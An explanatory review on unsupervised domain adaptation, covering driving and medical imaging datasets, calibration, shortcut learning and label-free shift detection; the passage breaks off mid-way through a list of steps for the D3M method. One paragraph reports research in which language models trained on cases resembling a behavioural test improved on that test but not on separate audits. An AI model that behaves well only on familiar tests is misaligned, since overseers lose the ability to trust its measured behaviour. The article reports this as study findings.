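# Unsupervised domain adaptation under distribution shift: when models trained in one setting fail silently in another

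## Domains, segmentation and how results are scored

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is a family of machine-learning methods for adapting a model trained on labelled data in one setting to another setting that has no labels. In a typical computer vision case, a team wants a network to find the road, cars and pedestrians in photographs taken from a moving vehicle. Labelling real photographs by hand is slow, so the team trains the network on frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where labels are easier to produce. On real streets, this network does noticeably worse than one trained on labelled photographs would. UDA methods aim to reduce that gap using unlabelled real photographs.

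How much accuracy adaptation could recover depends heavily on the network. *DAFormer* (2021), a paper on network designs for UDA, tested models on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs from mostly German streets. It scored them by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. An older convolutional network scored 34.3 after training on game frames alone and 72.1 after training on Cityscapes labels. SegFormer, a newer design, scored 45.6 and 76.4. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) started instead from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on a huge and varied image collection. It scored 71.8 from game frames alone, 79.8 after adaptation and 85.0 with Cityscapes labels. The gap between training on game frames and training on Cityscapes labels was therefore about 38 points for the older convolutional network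 and about 13 for DINOv2.

The game is the *source domain*, which supplies the labelled training images. The real streets are the *target domain*, where the model has to work and for which only unlabelled images are available. Formally, a domain is a joint probability distribution P(x, y) over images x and labels y. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the source distribution Pₛ(x, y) and the target distribution Pₜ(x, y).

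### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) can be written as P(x) P(y|x) or as P(y) P(x|y). Distribution shifts are usually classified by which factor changed while the other factor in the same product stayed the same.

*Covariate shift* means that Pₛ(x) ≠ Pₜ(x) while Pₛ(y|x) = Pₜ(y|x). The distribution of images changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, came close to producing this deliberately. They drove the same Swiss routes in clear daytime weather and in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, and matched the images by GPS. A wall looks different in fog but is still labelled as a wall. Milder versions also occur within a single dataset. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, found that a network scored 3.8 points higher on images from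 the end of the year than on the test set as a whole, and they suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason.

*Label shift* means that Pₛ(y) ≠ Pₜ(y) while Pₛ(x|y) = Pₜ(x|y). Each class looks as it did before, but some classes have become rarer or more common. Cityscapes has about 7.0 people per image. BDD100K, an American driving dataset, has 1.2, according to Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, because it includes motorways and other places where few people walk. If people looked the same in both, this would be pure label shift, and the correct probabilities on the target would follow from those on the source by reweighting:

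Pₜ(y|x) ∝ Pₛ(y|x) · Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y)

Suppose a blurred upright shape is equally likely to be a person or a pole in the source domain. If people are one sixth as common in the target domain and poles are just as common, the probability of a person drops from 50% to about 14%, but a network trained on the source domain's crowded streets will still output 50%.

*Concept shift* means that Pₛ(y|x) ≠ Pₜ(y|x), so the same image should get different labels in the source and target domains. In street scenes this happens mostly because annotation teams follow different rules. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tried to merge the labels of several driving datasets and found conflicts between Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide street collection. A kerb can be labelled pavement or terrain, and a cycle lane pavement or road, depending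 on the dataset's rules. Labels can also depart from the written rules. Both datasets' policies put pickups under "truck", but Zendel and colleagues found 2,654 pickups in Mapillary Vistas under "car" and 33 under "truck".

Real shifts mix all of these. Moving from the game to German streets changes the textures and light, the mix of objects, and the people and procedures behind the labels. The distinction still matters for UDA because unlabelled target images are samples only from Pₜ(x). However many there are, they show what the target looks like but not whether its annotators count a kerb as pavement.

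This also makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. Englert and Dubbelman trained a model on the labelled real street datasets other than Cityscapes and tested it on Cityscapes, where it scored notably lower than a model trained on Cityscapes itself. They suggest that mismatched annotation may explain part of the gap. Different cameras and cities could also explain some of it, but a few of the points still missing after adaptation are probably not due to differences in appearance.

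### What data each setting may use

UDA uses a labelled source set Dₛ = {(x, y)} and an unlabelled target set Dₜ = {x} to train a model meant to do well on the target. Several related problems differ only in which data can be used.

| Setting | Source data | Target images | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | labelled images | none | none |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | labelled images | unlabelled, available in advance | none |
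| Source-free adaptation | only a model trained on them | unlabelled, available in advance | none |
| Test-time adaptation | only a model trained on them | unlabelled, arriving during use | none |
| Semi-supervised learning | no separate source | a large unlabelled set | a few |
| Fully supervised learning | none needed | a labelled set | all |

*Domain generalisation* trains a model on source data alone, with the aim that it will work on domains it has never seen. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, treat it as the same setting as *source-only* training, the baseline that every UDA method has to beat. UDA instead aims for good performance on one particular target domain and doesn't guarantee it on others.

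*Semi-supervised learning* closely resembles UDA, since both train on labelled and unlabelled images, and Englert and colleagues use one training pipeline for both. However, semi-supervised learning assumes that all the images come from the same domain, so a model's early predictions on the unlabelled ones tend to be decent, whereas in UDA the two sets come from different domains and those predictions may be poor.

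In *source-free adaptation*, the source images are unavailable, as when a hospital receives a trained model but, for privacy reasons, none of the scans it was trained on. *Test-time adaptation* is stricter still, because the model adapts to whatever images come in while it is already making predictions. At the other extreme is the fully supervised model, which papers often call the *oracle* and whose score they use as a rough upper limit.

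### Segmentation, confidence and calibration

*Semantic segmentation* assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel of an image. The network takes in an image of height H and width W with three colour values per pixel, and puts out K numbers per pixel, one for each class. A function called softmax turns those raw scores z into class probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model predicts the class with the highest score. The class scores are positive and add up to 1 for any input, even a picture that contains none of the classes. For this reason, the benchmark by Zendel and colleagues includes abstract paintings and an indoor volleyball match, where the model should mark unknown regions as invalid.

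*Confidence* is the largest of the class probabilities. *Entropy* takes in all of them:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ K for K classes, when every class has an equal share (about 4.25 bits for the 19 classes that Cityscapes scores). Entropy usually falls as confidence, the highest class probability, rises, but two pixels with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, a pixel with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an entropy of 1 bit, while one with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.5 bits.

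Neither number is very useful unless it tracks how often the model is right. This agreement is called *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence equals the share of pixels it gets right, so that 80% of the pixels given confidence 0.8 are correct. To check this, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The check needs labels, and its result holds only for the distribution the labels came from. A model can be well calibrated on game frames but badly overconfident on photographs. Such a failure is *silent* if accuracy drops and the outputs show no sign of it.

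Parts of a night-time driving image can be so underexposed or blurred that people cannot tell what is there. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, argue that a robust model should be highly uncertain in those regions and confident elsewhere, so that the driving system can discount a doubtful prediction before it leads to a pedestrian's death. Their score lets a model label a pixel "invalid", which counts as correct if the pixel is unreadable, as does the true class, but as a mistake if the pixel is readable. Ordinary mIoU scores only the predicted class, so two models with equal mIoU can differ widely in how reliable their confidence is.

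### Why researchers report mIoU

The obvious score for segmentation is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right class. It breaks down in street scenes because a few classes cover most of the picture. Intersection over union (IoU) scores each class separately. With TP for the pixels correctly given the class, FP for those wrongly given it and FN for those of the class that the model missed,

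IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and mIoU is the plain average over classes. Take 1,000 pixels with three classes:

| True class | Called road | Called car | Called rider | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road (900 pixels) | 890 | 10 | 0 | 890 / 905 = 98.3% |
| Car (90 pixels) | 5 | 85 | 0 | 85 / 109 = 78.0% |
| Rider (10 pixels) | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 / 10 = 10.0% |

Pixel accuracy is (890 + 85 + 1) / 1,000, or 97.6%, which looks excellent, but the mIoU is about 62% because the model labels almost all of the rider's pixels as car. Those nine pixels also lower the car's IoU because they are false positives for that class.

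The same example shows a weakness in calibration. If the model gave every one of these pixels a confidence of 0.976, it would be perfectly calibrated by the definition above, even though it would misclassify nine out of ten rider pixels.

Scores can differ widely between classes even without any domain shift. A model that Yu and colleagues trained and tested on BDD100K reached an IoU of 94.3 on road, 22.1 on riders and 0 on trains, with a mean of 56.9 across all classes. When they also trained it on lane markings and drivable areas, road rose to 94.8, but riders fell to 7.1 and the mean fell to 53.3.

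With 19 classes, a single class can move the mean by as much as 5.3 points, so a modest improvement may come from one rare class rather than from better segmentation in general. IoU also pools pixels over the whole test set, so large, nearby objects dominate the score within each class. Cordts and colleagues proposed a variant that gives small objects more weight, but UDA papers mostly report plain mIoU. The usual measure of adaptation is the *gain*, which *Recent Advances in Deep Domain Adaptation Research for Semantic Segmentation in Urban Scenes* (2025) defines as the adapted model's mIoU on the target minus the source-only model's.

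### The price of labels and the standard datasets

The case for UDA rests on the time it takes to draw pixel-level labels. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control, so their 5,000 finely labelled images took upwards of 7,500 hours. Rough polygons take about seven minutes per image but lose the object boundaries. *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation* (2022) estimates that fine labels for BDD100K take around 75 minutes per image, based on ten trial images. Labelling takes longest in bad conditions, which is where a model trained in fine weather most needs labels. Each image in ACDC took 3.3 hours on average because annotators went over it a second time with the corresponding clear-weather image beside it.

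Synthetic images avoid nearly all of this labelling work. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) intercepted the traffic between *Grand Theft Auto V* and the graphics hardware, which let them recognise the same surface whenever the game drew it again. Once an annotator had labelled a surface, the label carried over to every frame in which it appeared. The resulting dataset, **GTA5**, has 24,966 frames and took 49 hours to label, or about seven seconds per frame. They estimate that labelling it by hand would have taken at least 12 person-years.

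**SYNTHIA** images come from a virtual city built for the dataset. *The SYNTHIA Dataset* (Ros, Sellart and colleagues, 2016) describes 13,400 frames from random viewpoints and 200,000 more from simulated drives through four seasons. UDA papers generally use a later subset of 9,400 images whose classes match those of Cityscapes.

**Cityscapes** is the most common target. It contains 5,000 finely labelled and 20,000 coarsely labelled images from 50 cities, and deliberately excludes heavy rain and snow. Two annotators who independently labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of pixels, so the reference labels contain some noise.

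**BDD100K** consists of 100,000 crowdsourced driving videos from the United States, with pixel labels for 10,000 images. Yu and colleagues report that models trained on Cityscapes do much worse on it, and show one that fails to recognise American traffic signs. Sakaridis and colleagues consider its labels for night-time images unreliable.

**Dark Zurich** has 8,779 images of the same streets by day, at twilight and at night, and 201 of the night images have fine labels. **ACDC**, from the same group, has 4,006 labelled images split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. In the 2021 ACDC paper, a model trained on Cityscapes scored only 38.0 mIoU on this dataset.

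**WildDash2** contains 5,032 scenes from dashcam videos in more than 150 countries, chosen for hazards such as glare, blur and dirty windscreens. Englert and Dubbelman use it only to test whether a model adapted to one set of streets still works on others.

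## Why models fail silently in a new setting

### What a test on source images covers

Developers usually hold back a random part of their labelled images, train on the rest and measure the model's error on the part they held back. This estimates the *risk*, the average loss over the source distribution:

Rₛ(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) ~ Pₛ

Here f is the model and ℓ is the penalty for a prediction, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimate is usually good. If a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 held-out images wrong, the standard error of that error rate is about 0.2 percentage points. But the calculation does not use the target distribution Pₜ. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the guarantee as applying to a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training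 distribution.

A model can have a low aggregate error on the source data and still fail on a rare kind of input. Suppose that 1% of the source images show snow, and that a classifier gets all of those wrong but only 1% of the others. Its source error is about 2%. In a target domain where half the images show snow, its error is about 50%, even though its error rate on each kind of image is the same as before. If the source contains no snow, the source error puts no limit on the error on snowy images.

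### Shortcuts

That argument shows only that a model can score well on the source and badly on the target. Neural networks also tend to learn shortcuts, which makes this outcome likely. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on ordinary test data but fails on systematically different data. Its simplest example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: the shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and the position. Held-out pictures follow the same pattern, so all three rules work on them too. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched the class.

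Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so networks often fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Standard networks also depend heavily on texture, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Training favours any feature that separates the classes, and once a simple feature works, the usual loss function does little to make the network learn another. More images of the same kind don't necessarily help, because most of the cows will still be on grass.

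Context is real information in the source setting. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested on things the image doesn't show, so the most accurate possible model for those images would have used it. Relying on such a correlation is a mistake only if the model will be used where the correlation no longer holds, and labelled source images can't show which correlations will fail.

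### The pneumonia networks

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) looked for this problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured the performance of their deep learning models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

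A network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on X-rays from the NIH. One trained at the NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. On X-rays from Indiana, the two networks scored 0.756 and 0.725, neither significantly below its score at the hospital where it was trained. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

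The network's AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set is suspicious, because it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. In the combined test set, roughly nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and roughly four in five without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs.

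Networks could easily learn this rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place in the image to mark left and right were strong clues, but most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To see whether the pneumonia networks exploited this, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall share of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how it was split between the hospitals. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), the preprint of the same study, gives these results:

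| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. Their scores in Indiana fell as this link grew stronger, but that result is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for its best and worst scores overlap.

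The comparisons between real hospitals are harder to interpret. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the drop may be concept shift. Label shift probably explains much of the damage to calibration. The ideal slope for a calibration plot is 1, but the slopes ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at the NIH to 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. A change in prevalence alone would not change the AUC within one hospital, though, so it can't explain the fall from 0.802 to 0.717.

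### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, which shortcuts in the source data alone can't explain. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines both the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.

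Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places, two copies disagreed on 51% of images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same classes.

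They also trained ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of retinal camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on this camera than on the standard test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration curves on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth, so checking calibration on source images may not show which models will stay calibrated on a new camera.

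The seed explains only a small part of the loss, though. All 50 copies failed badly on pixelated images, losing 56 points on average, and the differences between copies were small by comparison.

Differences between network designs can matter more. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared six designs for classifying brain tumours on MRI. Their accuracies on internal test images were statistically indistinguishable, between 94.5% and 95.6%, but differed widely on external images. The model that did best on the validation data generalised worst, so choosing a model by its source score may not help much.

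### Why confidence stays high

A network's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls, because it computes its confidence from the same features as its prediction. Suppose a network tells waterbirds from land birds by the background alone, and the background matches the bird in 95% of source images. The best confidence it can give is 0.95, which is perfectly calibrated on the source. In a target domain where the background matches only half the time, its accuracy falls to 50%, but its confidence stays at 0.95 because the images show water or land as clearly as before. If water and land backgrounds are also as common as they were in the source, the distribution of the model's outputs is the same in both domains.

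Most real shifts are less extreme. Blur or fog can weaken the features a network uses, and its confidence then often drops. But nothing in training on clear images makes it drop by the right amount, so researchers have to measure how far confidence and accuracy come apart. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

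ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ| / N) · |acc(Bₛ) − conf(Bₛ)|

Here acc(Bₛ) is the share of correct predictions in bin Bₛ, and conf(Bₛ) is the average confidence of all predictions in that bin. In the bird example, all predictions fall into one bin, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.45.

The classic measurements come from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to two sets of photographs, the small images of CIFAR-10 and the larger ones of ImageNet. One of the remedies they tested was *temperature scaling*, which divides all class scores by a number T before the softmax. Developers choose T on held-out source images; a T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, while the predicted class stays the same. Another was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. Across the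 distorted images, the ECE was:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion but much less well under strong distortion. Ensembles held up best, but their error also grew with the shift.

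Newer networks behave differently from these older ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent models tend to be underconfident on familiar data. Under shift, they became better calibrated or slightly overconfident, while older networks became much more overconfident. This helps users, but it doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are better at detecting their own errors, because a model that starts out underconfident can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident.

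Other recent results are less encouraging. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that a digit classifier calibrated on its source domains had an ECE of 1.54% on those domains and 16.2% on the target. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images, with their pretrained weights fixed, and found that they were overconfident under severe corruption. Replacing the simple final layer with a probabilistic one roughly halved the ECE but made calibration on clean images worse. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that ensembles improved segmentation of corrupted Cityscapes images but did not reliably fix the confidence, so the success of ensembles in 2019 may not carry over to street scenes.

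Calibrating on the source can even remove underconfidence that would have been useful on the target. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system (CheXpert) and tested them on X-rays from another (MIMIC-CXR). Both networks were underconfident on the source, so temperature scaling raised their confidence, with T between 0.75 and 0.82. On the target, this barely changed the ECE, but average confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and disease, from a range of 0.70–0.83 to 0.74–0.86.

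A well-calibrated network can still be highly confident when it is wrong. On its source images, the perfectly calibrated bird network is also 95% confident in its errors. One of the networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.022 for collapsed lungs on the target, but its average confidence on its errors was 0.83. For a doctor reading one X-ray, the network's confidence on its errors may matter more than its ECE.

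### Right outline, wrong class

In segmentation, a shortcut can make part of the output wrong while the rest still looks right. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) studies *label flips*, where a model finds an object's outline but gives it the wrong class. The earlier three-class example contains a label flip, since the model called most of the rider's pixels "car".

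The researchers used images with a background class (0) and two object classes (1 and 2). For a true class yᵢ and predicted class ŷᵢ at pixel i, they define

Flip = #{i : yᵢ ∈ {1, 2}, ŷᵢ ∈ {1, 2}, ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ} / #{i : yᵢ ∈ {1, 2}}

This is the share of true object pixels that the model assigns to the other object class. The remaining object pixels are either correct or *missed*, meaning the model labels them as background. Ordinary mIoU falls with either error but doesn't distinguish between them.

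Their first dataset pastes land birds and waterbirds onto pictures of land and water. In one training set the bird and background matched 95% of the time, and in the other 50%. The two sets were almost the same size, and the test images contained every combination equally often. With a ResNet-50 and the standard loss, the results per 1,000 true bird pixels were:

| Match in training | Correct | Flipped | Missed |
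|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 916 | 57 | 26 |
| 95% | 834 | 126 | 40 |

The strong correlation more than doubled the flips, while the model still marked about 960 of the 1,000 pixels as some kind of bird. Flips rose from 3.6–6.1% to 10.0–12.6% across all eight combinations of two networks and four training methods. They rose even with a method that gives extra weight to the worst-scoring combination of bird and background, and with one that alters the backgrounds during training.

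The evidence is weaker in the second dataset, which consists of real photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. Achara and colleagues describe a consistent increase in flips, but they rose in six of the eight combinations and fell in the other two. With the standard loss, they rose from 8.4% to 11.6% for ResNet-50 and from 2.5% to 3.3% for a newer transformer network. Other errors also mattered more. ResNet-50 missed about 11% of the animals' pixels at both levels of correlation.

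A further test replaced the background with a uniform colour at prediction time. If the models had relied only on the background to identify the class, this should have removed the effect of the correlation. Flips were still somewhat more common after training on the strongly correlated images, especially for the birds, which suggests that the correlation had also changed how the networks processed the animals. The flips weren't entirely silent, since they were concentrated in images where the models were unsure between the two object classes. But with the stronger correlation, they also spread to images where the models seemed more certain.

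### Whether shift is a standing problem

AI safety researchers treat distribution shift as a general problem for machine learning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to distributional change as one of five research problems, and were particularly concerned about systems that are highly confident but wrong in a new environment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) describe a similar gap when training language models to behave well. Training models directly on cases like those in a behavioural test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better to different situations.

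Shift will remain a problem in imaging if new settings keep differing in ways nobody can list in advance and models keep losing accuracy when they do. The first condition is easy to believe. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on software that finds lung nodules in CT scans, points to differences in scanner hardware, scanning protocols, image reconstruction and patients. Just five variants of each would give 625 combinations. Some differences also escape notice. Zech and colleagues discovered that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. They found only by looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

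Recent tests on outside data support the second part, though the size of the loss varies a lot. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AUC fell by 7.3 to 12.5 points from one hospital system to the other. Those figures are rough because the source scores rest on only 202 images. *Domain Shift in Breast DCE-MRI Tumor Segmentation* reports Dice scores, which measure overlap from 0 to 1. A model scored 0.687 on the largest centre when the training data included scans from that centre, and 0.469 when the data didn't. For another centre, the score dropped only from 0.446 to 0.402.

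Most researchers don't test their models on external data. The review *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* found that only 15 of 117 studies reported results on external data or across datasets, and that performance across datasets fell by 2.5 to 15 points. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found such tests in 27 of 78 studies, with a median loss of 6.4 points. Even apparently external data can be misleading. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* found that a third of a public test set wasn't independent of the training data, and that a dataset proposed for external validation largely duplicated it.

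Broader training data seems to narrow the gap. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger network pretrained on the JFT-300M dataset. It lost 31 points under heavy pixelation, compared with 56 for ResNet-50, although its larger size may explain some of the difference. DINOv2's smaller gap on street scenes is consistent with this. When tested in Indiana, Zech and colleagues' network trained on data from two hospitals scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained on data from one, but the confidence intervals overlap.

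However, broader training data helps only if it breaks the misleading correlations. Pooling data from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates gave the networks a shortcut that neither hospital's data contained alone. A broader dataset can also leave out cases that matter in the new setting. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* describes a model that recognised every internal image of diabetic eye disease and none of 457 external ones. Its training images mostly showed advanced disease, and the external images differed in severity and colour. The model never gave the correct class a probability above 0.17 on the external images. Correcting their colours restored part of its performance without any new labels.

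Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) targets one particular domain, so a team using it doesn't have to prepare for every possible setting. This advantage lasts only until the target domain changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

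## Detecting failure without labels

A hospital that installs a new scanner soon has plenty of unlabelled scans from it. Its staff may want to know whether these scans differ from the model's training images, how far the model's accuracy has fallen, and which predictions are wrong. Each question needs its own methods, because a model can stay accurate on scans that look quite different from its training images, and a radiologist who knows that 15% of its predictions are wrong still doesn't know which ones.

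### Tests for a change in the images

Statisticians treat the first problem as a *two-sample test*, which checks whether a sample of source images and a sample of target images could plausibly come from the same distribution. Standard tests lose power when each image consists of thousands of numbers, so most methods first reduce each image to a few numbers.

A *domain classifier* tests whether source and target images come from the same distribution. The developer labels every source image 0 and every target image 1, trains a network on half of each set to tell them apart, and tests it on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the network should do no better than chance on average. An accuracy of 60% on 20 held-out images is weak evidence of a difference, because guessing would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. On 200 images, guessing would do that well only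 about 0.3% of the time.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the two samples without training a classifier. It relies on a similarity function, or kernel, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

The scale σ is usually the median distance between points in the two samples combined. For m source images xᵢ and n target images x′ⱼ,

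MMD² = [1 / m(m−1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σᵢ,ⱼ κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the third is twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are the same, the terms nearly cancel. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample but 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is large, the developer shuffles the images between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples give a value at least as high.

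Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They simulated ten types of shift, for example by adding noise, rotating and zooming the images, or removing images of one class. They also tried reusing the model already in operation: take its class probabilities for each image and test, class by class, whether their distribution has changed. The tests detected the following shares of the simulated shifts at a significance level of 5%:

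| Test | 10 target images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The domain classifier did worst with few images because it has to learn to tell source from target using only half of them. Reusing the model's class probabilities worked best overall and takes almost no extra computation. The type of shift mattered even more than the choice of test. When all target images came from one class and some were also rotated, shifted and zoomed, 20 images were enough to detect the change every time. Weak noise went unnoticed nine times out of ten, even with 10,000 images.

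Reducing an image to a few numbers can hide a shift completely. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but speculate that it rarely happens unless someone causes it deliberately. It can happen more easily when a model relies on a shortcut. The bird network described earlier, which uses only the background, can produce the same distribution of outputs in both domains while its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, so a test on its outputs would miss the shift. A domain classifier trained on the images themselves could still detect the unfamiliar combinations of bird and background.

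### Harmful and harmless shifts

The tests also detect shifts that don't reduce accuracy. One of the datasets in *Failing Loudly* contains photographs of objects from all sides. The researchers trained a classifier on views from 0° to 175° and tested it on views from 180° to 355°. The tests correctly detected a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had treated the two sets as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which made no practical difference to accuracy.

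A stronger signal from a test for distribution shift does not necessarily mean more harm. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight prediction tasks on supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models were decision-tree ensembles that gave sets of candidate answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time. The share of sets that include the right answer is called *coverage*. After the shift, coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. MMD, a domain classifier and a statistic from credit scoring detected a shift in all eight tasks, but none had a correlation above 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

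Eight tasks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. However, the domain classifier distinguished the two periods with over 99.9% accuracy on every task, so its accuracy could barely be used to rank the tasks by severity. A model's dependence on a single input was more informative, with a correlation of 0.83 between heavier dependence and greater coverage loss across the same eight tasks. That fits the earlier evidence on shortcuts, although the correlation was only 0.43 for a small neural network.

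A monitor for harmful shift therefore has to take the model into account as well as the data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one called D3M, which measures how easily the model's predictions could have been different. Its final layer produces a probability distribution over class scores instead of one fixed set of scores. The method then works as follows:

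1. Take a batch of m held-out source images and record the model's average prediction ȳᵢ for each.
2. Draw K alternative sets of predictions from the distribution. For each set k, compute the share of images on which it disagrees with the average prediction, (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ], and keep the largest of the K shares.
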